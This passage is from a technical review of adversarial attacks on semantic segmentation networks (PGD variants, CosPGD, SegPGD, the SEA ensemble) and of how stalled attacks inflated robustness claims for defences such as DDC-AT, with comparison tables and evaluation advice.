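An attack can also be faster without reaching a lower final mIoU, so speed and final mIoU need separate measurements. Zhang and colleagues report that RP-PGD misclassified nearly as many pixels after 2 iterations as PGD did after 10, on both VOC and Cityscapes. RP-PGD also reached a lower final mIoU. On a VOC PSPNet adversarially trained with 3-step attacks, it reduced mIoU to 7.69 after 100 iterations, while Gu and colleagues measured 13.89 for PGD on a model trained the same way.

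The number of iterations matters more as ε grows. Agnihotri and colleagues ran CosPGD and SegPGD for different lengths on the adversarially trained VOC UPerNet from Croce and colleagues, using APGD as the search. The pixel accuracy that remained was:

| Attack and ε | 10 iterations | 20 | 50 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD, 4/255 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| CosPGD, 8/255 | 76.4 | 74.9 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 72.8 |
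| CosPGD, 12/255 | 55.3 | 45.7 | 39.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 |
| CosPGD, 16/255 | 41.4 | 24.9 | 14.8 | 10.7 | 8.8 |
| SegPGD, 12/255 | 58.1 | 51.4 | 43.0 | 39.3 | 35.9 |
| SegPGD, 16/255 | 45.0 | 33.9 | 20.9 | 16.3 | 12.2 |

At 4/255, the budget used in training, ten iterations give the same score as 300. At 12/255, stopping after ten would overstate the accuracy by more than 20 points. At that budget, SegPGD needed about three times as many iterations as CosPGD to bring accuracy down to 36%. But it overtook CosPGD on mIoU between 100 and 300 iterations, when its mIoU fell from 12.78 to 11.27 while CosPGD's barely moved, from 12.67 to 12.66.

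Croce and colleagues tested when more iterations stop strengthening the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), a combination of three attacks described later in this section. Going from 50 to 300 iterations per attack lowered accuracy and mIoU substantially, but going from 300 to 500 lowered them by only about 0.1 points more, at both 8/255 and 12/255. They settled on 300, and Matyasko and colleagues later used the same number.

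Very short runs can rank models wrongly. After 3 iterations of SegPGD, the standard VOC PSPNet looked more robust than DeepLabv3, with an mIoU of 9.19 against 6.76, but DeepLabv3 scored higher from 5 iterations on. With CosPGD, PSPNet was ahead by 7.03 to 4.44 after 3 iterations and still ahead after 5. The order changed only at 10, when both scores were already below 1. These scores, reported by Agnihotri and colleagues, contradict their claim that CosPGD finds the final order even with few iterations.

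Agnihotri and colleagues ran targeted optical flow attacks on RAFT and measured the average distance between the predicted flow and a zero-motion target. On *Sintel*, PGD's distance was 2.8 pixels after both 20 and 40 iterations, while CosPGD's fell from 2.0 to 1.6. On KITTI 2015, a set of driving scenes, PGD's distance fell from 8.1 to 7.3 over the same iterations and CosPGD's from 6.5 to 4.8. PGD therefore reached a plateau on *Sintel* but not on KITTI 2015, although the network architecture and the kind of target were the same.

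### Six losses with the same search

Matyasko and colleagues compared six losses with the same search and number of iterations. They attacked seven models at three budgets each, which makes 21 settings, and ranked the attacks in every setting. A rank of 1 is the strongest. The table gives the average ranks, followed by the scores on the adversarially trained VOC UPerNet:

| Loss | Average rank, accuracy | Average rank, mIoU | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 12/255 | mIoU at 12/255 |
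|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.95 | 5.86 | 89.0 | 77.2 | 53.1 | 23.2 |
| SegPGD | 4.05 | 3.52 | 88.7 | 73.0 | 35.9 | 11.6 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 3.71 | 3.86 | 88.7 | 74.0 | 38.4 | 15.2 |
| CosPGD | 2.81 | 2.57 | 88.8 | 73.1 | 34.6 | 12.6 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.43 | 2.76 | 89.2 | 73.8 | 31.5 | 10.1 |
| TsallisPGD | 1.38 | 1.57 | 88.7 | 72.8 | 30.7 | 9.7 |

(The cross-entropy accuracy of 52.4% in the earlier table of fixed q values comes from a separate experiment on the same model.)

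TsallisPGD was the strongest attack, or tied for strongest, in 16 of the 21 settings by accuracy and 13 by mIoU. Average ranks do not show how large the differences are, however. Mean accuracy over all 21 settings was 39.5% for cross-entropy, 32.2% for SegPGD, 31.0% for Jensen-Shannon, 29.8% for CosPGD, 29.5% for the masked loss and 29.2% for TsallisPGD. Replacing cross-entropy with any of the others lowers mean accuracy by at least seven points, while the best two differ by 0.3 points.

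The choice of loss matters little when few pixels can be flipped. On the VOC UPerNet at 4/255, all six losses left accuracy between 88.7% and 89.2%, with the masked loss the weakest. This agreement is consistent with the model resisting most perturbations of that size, although all six attacks could be missing the same successful perturbations. At 12/255, the accuracies are more than 22 points apart.

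Cross-entropy attacks can also plateau as the perturbation budget grows. On a standard Cityscapes PSPNet, cross-entropy left 5.3% of pixels correctly classified at 0.5/255 and 3.9% at 1/255. The masked loss left 0.2% at the smaller budget and none at the larger. As swamping would predict, doubling the budget did little to help the cross-entropy attack, which kept targeting pixels that were already misclassified.

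TsallisPGD's advantage is least reliable on the models trained with DDC-AT, the early defence described in the previous section. On the Cityscapes version at 1/255, it left 4.1% of pixels correct, compared with 2.7% for the masked loss, 3.0% for CosPGD and 3.8% for Jensen-Shannon. Its schedule ends with ordinary cross-entropy, which did very badly on this model. That final stage may have made some misclassified pixels correct again, but the experiment doesn't include the scores from partway through a run needed to check this.

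### Why CosPGD's score fell from 56.6% to 34.6%

As the previous section showed, CosPGD and SegPGD were much more effective against the VOC UPerNet at 12/255 in Matyasko and colleagues' tests than in Croce and colleagues' tests, while the masked and Jensen-Shannon scores hardly changed. A difference in the model or the test images would probably have changed all four scores, so the gap must come mainly from how the two studies ran CosPGD and SegPGD.

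Croce and colleagues had no published code for either attack, so they wrote their own versions, with plain PGD as the search and a sigmoid in CosPGD's weight. Agnihotri and colleagues later ran both versions of CosPGD, and SegPGD, with the search from SEA. Together, the two studies make it possible to change one thing at a time:

| Version of the attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
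| CosPGD, sigmoid, plain PGD | 89.0 | 77.8 | 56.6 |
| CosPGD, sigmoid, APGD | 88.6 | 76.0 | 47.4 |
| CosPGD, softmax, APGD | 88.5 | 72.8 | 34.6 |
| SegPGD, plain PGD | 88.7 | 74.2 | 45.3 |
| SegPGD, APGD | 88.4 | 72.9 | 35.9 |

At 12/255, changing the search lowered the model's accuracy by 9.2 points under CosPGD and 9.4 under SegPGD. Replacing the sigmoid with the softmax lowered it by another 12.8 points under CosPGD. So a little over two fifths of CosPGD's improvement came from the search and the rest from the weight formula. The split could be different if the softmax came first, since neither study includes the softmax version with plain PGD on this model. The final scores almost exactly match those of Matyasko and colleagues, who therefore probably used the softmax as well.

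The nine points from the search also reflect more than the choice between PGD and APGD. Croce and colleagues tuned PGD's step size at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 and extrapolated it to the others. They had not checked the step of 0.006 (about one and a half brightness levels) at 12/255, where both attacks fell furthest behind. A better step might have closed part of the gap without APGD.

Their choice of the final image could also have weakened the attack. For each image, they kept the iterate with the highest loss, but they don't specify whether this was CosPGD's own weighted loss or ordinary cross-entropy. The weighted loss would sometimes have led them to discard the better perturbation. In a two-class model, a pixel with a true-class probability of 0.4 has a weighted loss of about 0.51, while one at 0.01 has only 0.05, although both are misclassified and the second is much less likely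 to revert. Ordinary cross-entropy would not have this problem.

These details were enough to reverse the ranking of SegPGD and CosPGD. SegPGD left fewer correct pixels in all 18 settings that Croce and colleagues tested, while CosPGD beat SegPGD in 17 of 21 settings when both used the same search. The two studies share only some of their models, but the ranking also reversed on one they share, the VOC UPerNet at 12/255.

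The results for RP-PGD raise a similar doubt. Zhang and colleagues report that it is stronger than CosPGD, and it reduced the mIoU of a standard VOC PSPNet to 0.48 after 100 iterations. But in Agnihotri and colleagues' own tests, with the same architecture and step size and almost the same ε, CosPGD reduced mIoU to 0.04 after 20 iterations and 0.0002 after 100. Either the CosPGD in Zhang and colleagues' comparison must have been considerably weaker, or their PSPNet must have been considerably harder to attack. PGD's scores on this architecture are much more consistent, with Gu and colleagues measuring 3.37 after 100 iterations and Agnihotri and colleagues 3.72.

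### How SEA combines attacks

SEA runs three attacks of 300 iterations each, one with the Jensen-Shannon loss, one with the masked cross-entropy, and one with a balanced version of the masked cross-entropy that Croce and colleagues designed to lower mIoU.

An attacker can't easily maximise the damage to mIoU directly, because the score depends on pixel counts from the whole test set, while the attack sees one image at a time. Croce and colleagues therefore use an upper bound. For each class,

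IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN) ≤ TP / (TP + FN) = TP / N

where N is the number of pixels that belong to the class. The mean of TP/N over the classes can't be lower than the mIoU. It is also a weighted count of correct pixels in which each pixel of a class counts 1/N, so the attack can work on it image by image. If a dataset has 90 road pixels and 10 bicycle pixels, each correct bicycle pixel gets nine times the weight of a correct road pixel. Croce and colleagues take N from the training set, so the attack needs no counts from the test images.

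The bound leaves out false positives. When an attack changes the prediction for a road pixel to "bicycle", the IoU of both classes falls, but the bound includes only the drop for road. The balanced loss therefore does not distinguish between wrong classes. It still gave the lowest mIoU of the five single attacks in 15 of 18 settings.

For accuracy, SEA keeps whichever of the three perturbations leaves the fewest correct pixels in each image. For mIoU, the effect of one image depends on the pixel counts from all the others, so SEA can't choose each image's perturbation independently. It starts with the attack that has the lowest overall mIoU, then goes through the images in random order, switching an image to another attack whenever that lowers the overall mIoU. It repeats this until nothing improves, usually after 5 to 10 rounds. This may not find the combination with the lowest mIoU, but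 the extra computation is negligible.

### Why an ensemble beats its best member

An ensemble of attacks does better than any single member when different attacks stall on different images. Suppose one attack leaves 20% of the pixels correct in image A and 60% in image B, while another leaves 50% and 30%. Each attack averages 40%, but keeping the lower figure for each image gives an average of 25%. If one attack were stronger on every image, adding the other would not lower the average.

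The table compares the accuracy left by SEA with that of its best single attack, TsallisPGD, and the combination of several fixed values of q from the earlier Tsallis experiment:

| Model and ε | Best single attack in SEA | SEA | TsallisPGD | Several values of q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, VOC, 4/255 | 88.7 | 88.6 | 88.7 | 88.6 |
| 8/255 | 73.9 | 71.7 | 72.8 | 71.2 |
| 12/255 | 31.5 | 28.1 | 30.7 | 27.2 |
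| Segmenter, ADE20K, 4/255 | 55.6 | 55.3 | 55.4 | 55.2 |
| 8/255 | 34.2 | 33.3 | 34.0 | 32.9 |
| 12/255 | 10.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 8.3 |

In every row, TsallisPGD matches or beats the best single attack in SEA but does worse than SEA as a whole. SEA uses 900 iterations in total and TsallisPGD uses 300, but the extra iterations alone can't explain SEA's gain, because lengthening each of its three runs from 300 to 500 iterations had almost no effect. New runs with different losses found perturbations that longer runs did not.

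The last column also shows that SEA had not found the strongest possible perturbations, even though its score had stopped improving with more iterations. Combining several values of q lowered accuracy by up to another 0.9 points. SEA still lowered mIoU more at the larger budgets, to 5.5 against 7.3 on the VOC model at 12/255, probably because it includes a loss designed for that metric.

Results for pairs of losses suggest where SEA's gain comes from. At 8/255 on the VOC model, the masked and Jensen-Shannon losses left 74.0% and 73.9% separately and 72.2% together. They were almost equally strong on average, so they must have done best on different images. Adding the balanced loss brought the figure down to 71.7%.

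The 31.6% accuracy reported for the two masked losses together at 12/255 is probably an error or comes from a different set of runs, because it doesn't fit with the other results. The ordinary masked loss alone left 31.5%, so the balanced masked loss would hardly ever have given the better result for an image. Yet adding the balanced loss to the other two losses lowered accuracy from 29.4% to 28.1%, which is impossible if it never beat the ordinary masked loss on any image. The difference is too large to come from rounding.

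As with the combined values of q, part of the gain could also come from repeated random starts. Croce and colleagues found that the average accuracy hardly changed between random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points for the masked loss at 12/255. But lucky and unlucky runs largely cancel out in an average over 1,449 images. If chance affects each image independently, a deviation of 0.3 points in the average corresponds to about 11 points for a single image. Taking the lowest accuracy from three runs for each image could then lower the average by several points, enough to account for all of SEA's gain. Running the masked loss three times with different seeds, and combining the results in the same way, would show how much of the gain comes from using different losses.

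## What stalled attacks mean for robustness claims and training

When an attack stalls during an evaluation, the model appears more robust than it is. When an attack stalls during adversarial training, the model learns from weaker attacks than it could have. Both problems may have affected the early defence DDC-AT.

### How DDC-AT trains a model

In *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation*, Xu, Zhao and Jia (2020) started from a simple form of adversarial training in which half of each batch is clean images and half is attacked ones. The attack is PGD without the random starting point. It takes three steps of 0.01 along the sign of the cross-entropy gradient, with ε = 0.03, or about 8/255.

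This kind of training usually makes a model somewhat worse on clean images. To limit the loss, DDC-AT gives the network three output branches during training:

- The main branch learns from all pixels in attacked images, and from clean pixels whose predicted label stays the same under attack.
- The auxiliary branch learns from clean pixels whose predicted label changes under attack.
- The mask branch learns to predict which clean pixels belong to which of the other two.

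Clean pixels move to the main branch once the attack no longer changes their label. By the end of training almost all of them have moved, and the finished model uses only the main branch.

Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the pixels have become robust. It could also mean that the model has learned to defeat one particular three-step attack, and their own results with longer attacks point that way. These are the mIoU scores for PSPNet on VOC:

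| Training | No attack | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.9 | 18.9 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Half attacked images | 74.3 | 68.1 | 44.5 | 27.9 |
| DDC-AT | 76.0 | 75.6 | 47.9 | 33.8 |

DDC-AT lost less than half a point after two steps and nearly 28 points in the next two. Two steps of 0.01 can't use the whole budget of 0.03, so the two-step column reports results for a smaller perturbation than the stated ε.

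Xu and colleagues also tried perturbations computed on a different network, an adversarially trained DeepLabv3. With two steps, these transferred perturbations cut the DDC-AT PSPNet's score to 61.5, while the direct attack cut it only to 75.6. An attacker with full access to the PSPNet could have used the same transferred perturbations, so the direct attack failed to find much stronger perturbations that were available to it. At four steps the direct attack was stronger, as one would expect.

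They nevertheless reported that mIoU after 10 or 20 steps was within 2.5 points of the six-step result, and they treated the long runs as a lower bound on performance.

### How the defence collapsed

Gu and colleagues downloaded the published DDC-AT models and ran PGD for longer. On the VOC PSPNet, mIoU compared with that of their own model, which they trained with three-step PGD, as follows:

| Training | 10 iterations | 20 | 40 | 100 |
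|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT | 28.46 | 19.03 | 14.30 | 10.51 |
| Three-step PGD | 20.04 | 17.34 | 15.84 | 13.89 |

DDC-AT lost more than nine points between 10 and 20 iterations, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim. The random start and differences between trained copies of the model may explain part of the discrepancy. DDC-AT was eight points ahead of plain adversarial training after 10 iterations but behind it after 40, so its apparent advantage came from stopping the attack early.

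Even 100 attack iterations made the VOC PSPNet look more robust than it was. When Croce and colleagues attacked it with SEA, their ensemble of three losses, pixel accuracy fell from 92.8% to 0.0% at 8/255. At 2/255, a quarter of the budget used in training, accuracy was already 0.2%.

These scores come from different evaluation procedures as well as different attacks. Halmosi and colleagues point out that the DDC-AT and SegPGD papers attack overlapping tiles of each image and average the predictions where the tiles overlap, which improves the predictions. Croce and colleagues attack a single central crop. The averaging may therefore account for some of the gap between an mIoU of 10.51 and zero.

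### Ten attacks on every image

Halmosi and colleagues ran ten attacks on each image at ε = 8/255 and kept the most successful one. They tested 22 robust models, including 12 trained on half clean and half attacked images. Four of these 12 were trained with DDC-AT, four with PGD and four with SegPGD. Under the attacks, none of the 12 classified more than 0.51% of pixels correctly.

Their results for DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes show how badly a single attack can mislead. The scores are mIoU averaged over images:

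| Attack | Standard model | DDC-AT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.18 | 49.63 |
| DAG, step 0.001 | 5.48 | 45.29 |
| DAG, step 0.003 | 1.04 | 20.80 |
| PDPGD | 1.48 | 11.22 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 1.51 | 1.03 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Best of ten for each image | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Testing DDC-AT only with DAG at the smaller step makes it look far more robust than it is. That attack takes just four points off the defended model's score, but tripling the step more than halves the score, and a different loss brings it close to zero. The smaller-step attack also destroys the standard model's score, so it doesn't look broken. Testing an attack on an undefended model is a useful check for bugs, but it doesn't show that the attack will work on a defended one.

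#### What an average over the test set can hide

Pooling pixels over the whole test set, as researchers normally do for mIoU, gives large objects more influence. Suppose one image contains a bird of 9,000 pixels and another a bird of 1,000. If an attack makes the model miss the small bird entirely but still segment the large one perfectly, the pooled IoU for birds is 90%, but the average over the two images is 50%.

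This matters for the most robust models in the comparison, the UPerNets from Croce and colleagues. On the smaller one, the ten attacks lowered pooled mIoU from 72.09 to 32.79, but per-image mIoU fell further, from 74.07 to 13.20. Halmosi and colleagues conclude that the model is robust on large objects at the expense of small ones, and their example images fit this.

But the per-image score may exaggerate the effect. Their formula is undefined for a class that appears in neither the image nor the prediction, so the code has to handle such classes separately. If it skips them, a few mislabelled pixels can lower the score sharply. For an image of a bird against a background, with an IoU of 90% for each, the score would drop from 90% to 45% if the model also labelled one pixel "cat" and another "dog".

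A simpler problem with pixel accuracy is that background makes up 74% of the pixels in the VOC validation set, so the pixels still classified correctly when an attack stalls may be mostly background. On the same UPerNet, accuracy under attack was 71.84% over all pixels and 52.99% without the background.

### Does a stronger attack train a stronger model?

Adversarial training nests one optimisation problem inside another:

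min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In adversarial training, the inner problem is the attack, which searches for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most. The outer problem adjusts the model's weights θ to lower the average loss on the attacked training images. If the attack stalls, the model trains on perturbations that leave many pixels correctly classified, and it may learn little about the perturbations the attack missed. Training with an attack that stalls less should therefore produce a more robust model.

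Gu and colleagues tested this by replacing PGD with SegPGD in the inner problem. They then attacked the finished PSPNets with 100 iterations of PGD, which left these mIoU scores:

| Training attack | VOC, 3 steps | VOC, 7 steps | Cityscapes, 3 steps | Cityscapes, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 13.89 | 16.97 | 3.95 | 22.80 |
| SegPGD | 14.49 | 19.23 | 13.04 | 23.13 |

Training with SegPGD produced more robust models than training with PGD in every comparison, but the margin was wide only on Cityscapes with three attack steps. In that setting, increasing PGD from three steps to seven improved robustness far more than switching to SegPGD did.

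These scores also come from PGD with cross-entropy, the attack whose stalling SegPGD was supposed to fix. When Gu and colleagues attacked the VOC models with 100 iterations of SegPGD instead, the advantage of SegPGD training was 0.7 points with three steps and 0.8 with seven. Xu and colleagues trained the same architecture on VOC more than once and found standard deviations of three to four points under a six-step attack, so gains below one point could easily be chance.

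#### RP-PGD and EroSeg

Zhang and colleagues make the same case for RP-PGD, arguing that training with weak attacks creates a false sense of robustness. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* compares five training attacks on two architectures and two datasets. Averaged over those four combinations, mIoU under 20 iterations of PGD was:

| Training attack | 3 steps | 7 steps |
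|---|---|---|
| PGD | 17.4 | 21.4 |
| SegPGD | 17.0 | 19.4 |
| CosPGD | 16.9 | 22.1 |
| RP-PGD | 18.5 | 22.9 |
| EroSeg | 19.4 | 23.8 |

EroSeg training ranked first, and RP-PGD training scored higher than PGD training in all eight individual comparisons. These results support the idea that training with stronger attacks helps. However, SegPGD is also a stronger attack than PGD, yet training with it gave a lower score than PGD training in seven of the eight comparisons, including all four with seven steps. This contradicts the results of Gu and colleagues.

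The models trained with EroSeg also scored three to five mIoU points higher on clean images, on average, than those trained with PGD, so part of their lead under attack may reflect better segmentation in general. The paper lists α, the usual symbol for step size, as 0.001. If training used that step size, three steps would change a colour value by less than one brightness level, and training on such small perturbations could explain the good clean scores.

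The bigger problem is the evaluation of EroSeg training, which uses only PGD with 10 and 20 iterations and the Carlini-Wagner attack, an older method from image classification. DDC-AT also appeared fairly robust at 10 iterations. EroSeg training combines the losses on clean and attacked images, much like the models whose performance Halmosi and colleagues reduced to almost zero. Its ranking may not hold under stronger attacks.

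#### The test with stronger attacks

Halmosi and colleagues also trained PSPNet and DeepLabv3 on attacked images only, once with PGD and once with SegPGD, using the same settings for both. The ten attacks left the following pixel accuracy and pooled mIoU:

| Model | PGD training | SegPGD training |
|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, VOC | 39.25 / 5.37 | 46.15 / 5.88 |
| DeepLabv3, VOC | 46.16 / 5.70 | 48.04 / 6.20 |
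| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 51.45 / 16.37 | 69.84 / 20.29 |
| DeepLabv3, Cityscapes | 48.38 / 15.73 | 68.76 / 20.72 |

On Cityscapes, training with SegPGD raised accuracy under attack by 18 to 20 points and mIoU by four to five, while lowering mIoU on clean images by less than two points. This is the best evidence that an attack that stalls less easily is better for training.

The VOC results are less informative because those models perform poorly even without an attack. Their clean mIoU is about 24, compared with 69 for standard training, and under attack they classify fewer than one in ten non-background pixels correctly.

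#### Why the SEA losses didn't help

Croce and colleagues found no improvement over cross-entropy when they trained with their new losses. They don't give figures, but they say the result was to be expected, since the fading gradient that makes the Jensen-Shannon loss good for attacks is a drawback in training.

That explanation applies to the outer problem, so it's no reason to avoid the Jensen-Shannon loss in the inner one, where a fading gradient is an advantage. SegPGD training changes only the inner attack and still updates the weights with ordinary cross-entropy, so if Croce and colleagues changed the loss in both places, their result doesn't contradict the gains on Cityscapes. An experiment that changes only the inner loss and tests the trained models with a strong ensemble of attacks could settle this.

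### Training steps and starting weights

Croce and colleagues trained their robust models using plain PGD with cross-entropy at ε = 4/255. Their recipe, PIR-AT (Pre-trained ImageNet Robust adversarial training), stood out because it initialized the backbone from an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier instead of an ordinary one. The rest of the model started from random weights.

The table shows the accuracy of a UPerNet on VOC, with SEA as the attack. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

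| Starting backbone | Attack steps | Epochs | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 93.4 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 93.1 | 86.5 | 44.1 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 91.9 | 86.7 | 65.3 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 92.8 | 88.6 | 71.5 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 92.9 | 86.7 | 50.2 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 92.7 | 88.6 | 71.7 |

The first model has almost no robustness, although it was trained only on attacked images. Using five attack steps, training for six times as long, or starting from a robust backbone each raised its accuracy at 4/255 to about 87%. So a two-step attack with cross-entropy can be strong enough for training, depending on the model's starting point.

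The three fixes look equivalent at 4/255, but at 8/255 the five-step model is 15 points ahead of the two-step model with a robust backbone. On ADE20K, a robust backbone didn't fully make up for a short attack even at 4/255. Two-step training gave 0.4% with an ordinary backbone and 45.9% with a robust one, while five-step training gave 52.2% and 55.5%, respectively.

The main argument for a robust backbone is that it reduces the computation needed for training. Training with k attack steps takes about k + 1 times as much computation as standard training, so five steps take twice as much as two. With five steps, 50 epochs from a robust backbone matched 300 from an ordinary one. This comparison excludes the computation needed to make the backbone robust, but suitable classifiers are freely available.

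These differences are much larger than most differences between training attacks. A comparison of training attacks that uses one step count and one kind of backbone may therefore be a poor guide to how the attacks would rank under a better recipe.

### Telling a stalled attack from a robust model

Testing at a larger ε is an easy first check for a stalled attack. Every perturbation allowed at a small ε is also allowed at a larger one, so a model's true accuracy under attack can't rise as ε grows. On the DDC-AT PSPNet, the version of CosPGD that Croce and colleagues ran left 4.5% of pixels correct at 8/255, while SEA left 0.2% at 2/255. CosPGD did worse with four times the budget, so it had clearly stalled. Accuracy should also reach zero once ε is large enough, and if it doesn't, either the attack is broken or the gradients are useless.

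Longer runs would have exposed DDC-AT's weakness early on, but a flat curve shows only that one attack has stopped improving. The evaluation therefore also needs several losses, and preferably more than one search method. It should run every attack on each image and count the strongest result. In tests by Halmosi and colleagues on the smaller UPerNet, the attack that was most often the strongest was so on only 45.8% of images. Reporting the spread of scores across images, and scores that exclude the background, would also show whether the pixels still classified correctly belong to a few large regions.

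Transferred perturbations provide another check, which DDC-AT failed in its original evaluation. Croce and colleagues ran the same check on their robust Segmenter for ADE20K at 8/255. Perturbations from an ordinary Segmenter left 68.6% of pixels correct, and those from an adversarially trained one left 63.1%. SEA, which attacked the model directly, left 33.3%. Because the direct attack was much stronger, the check gave no sign of misleading gradients.

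### What gradient masking would still hide

All three losses in SEA depend on the gradient of the same model. If that gradient is misleading, all three attacks can stall, and neither agreement between them nor a longer run would reveal the problem. Raising ε catches the worst cases, but a model's gradients could be good enough for an attack to find large adversarial perturbations and still miss small ones.

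Croce and colleagues acknowledge that SEA may overestimate the robustness of models that mask their gradients. They think this is rarely a problem after adversarial training, and SEA did break DDC-AT, even though Halmosi and Jelasity had concluded that DDC-AT's gradients were obfuscated. For other defences, they recommend adding a strong attack that doesn't use gradients, but they leave its design to future work.

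The current alternatives are weak. A transferred perturbation can expose a bad direct attack, but it often fails because it was optimised for another model. Attacks that use only the predicted labels avoid the gradient, but the one Chen and colleagues studied also soon stalled. A model that survives either kind of attack may still be vulnerable to other small perturbations.
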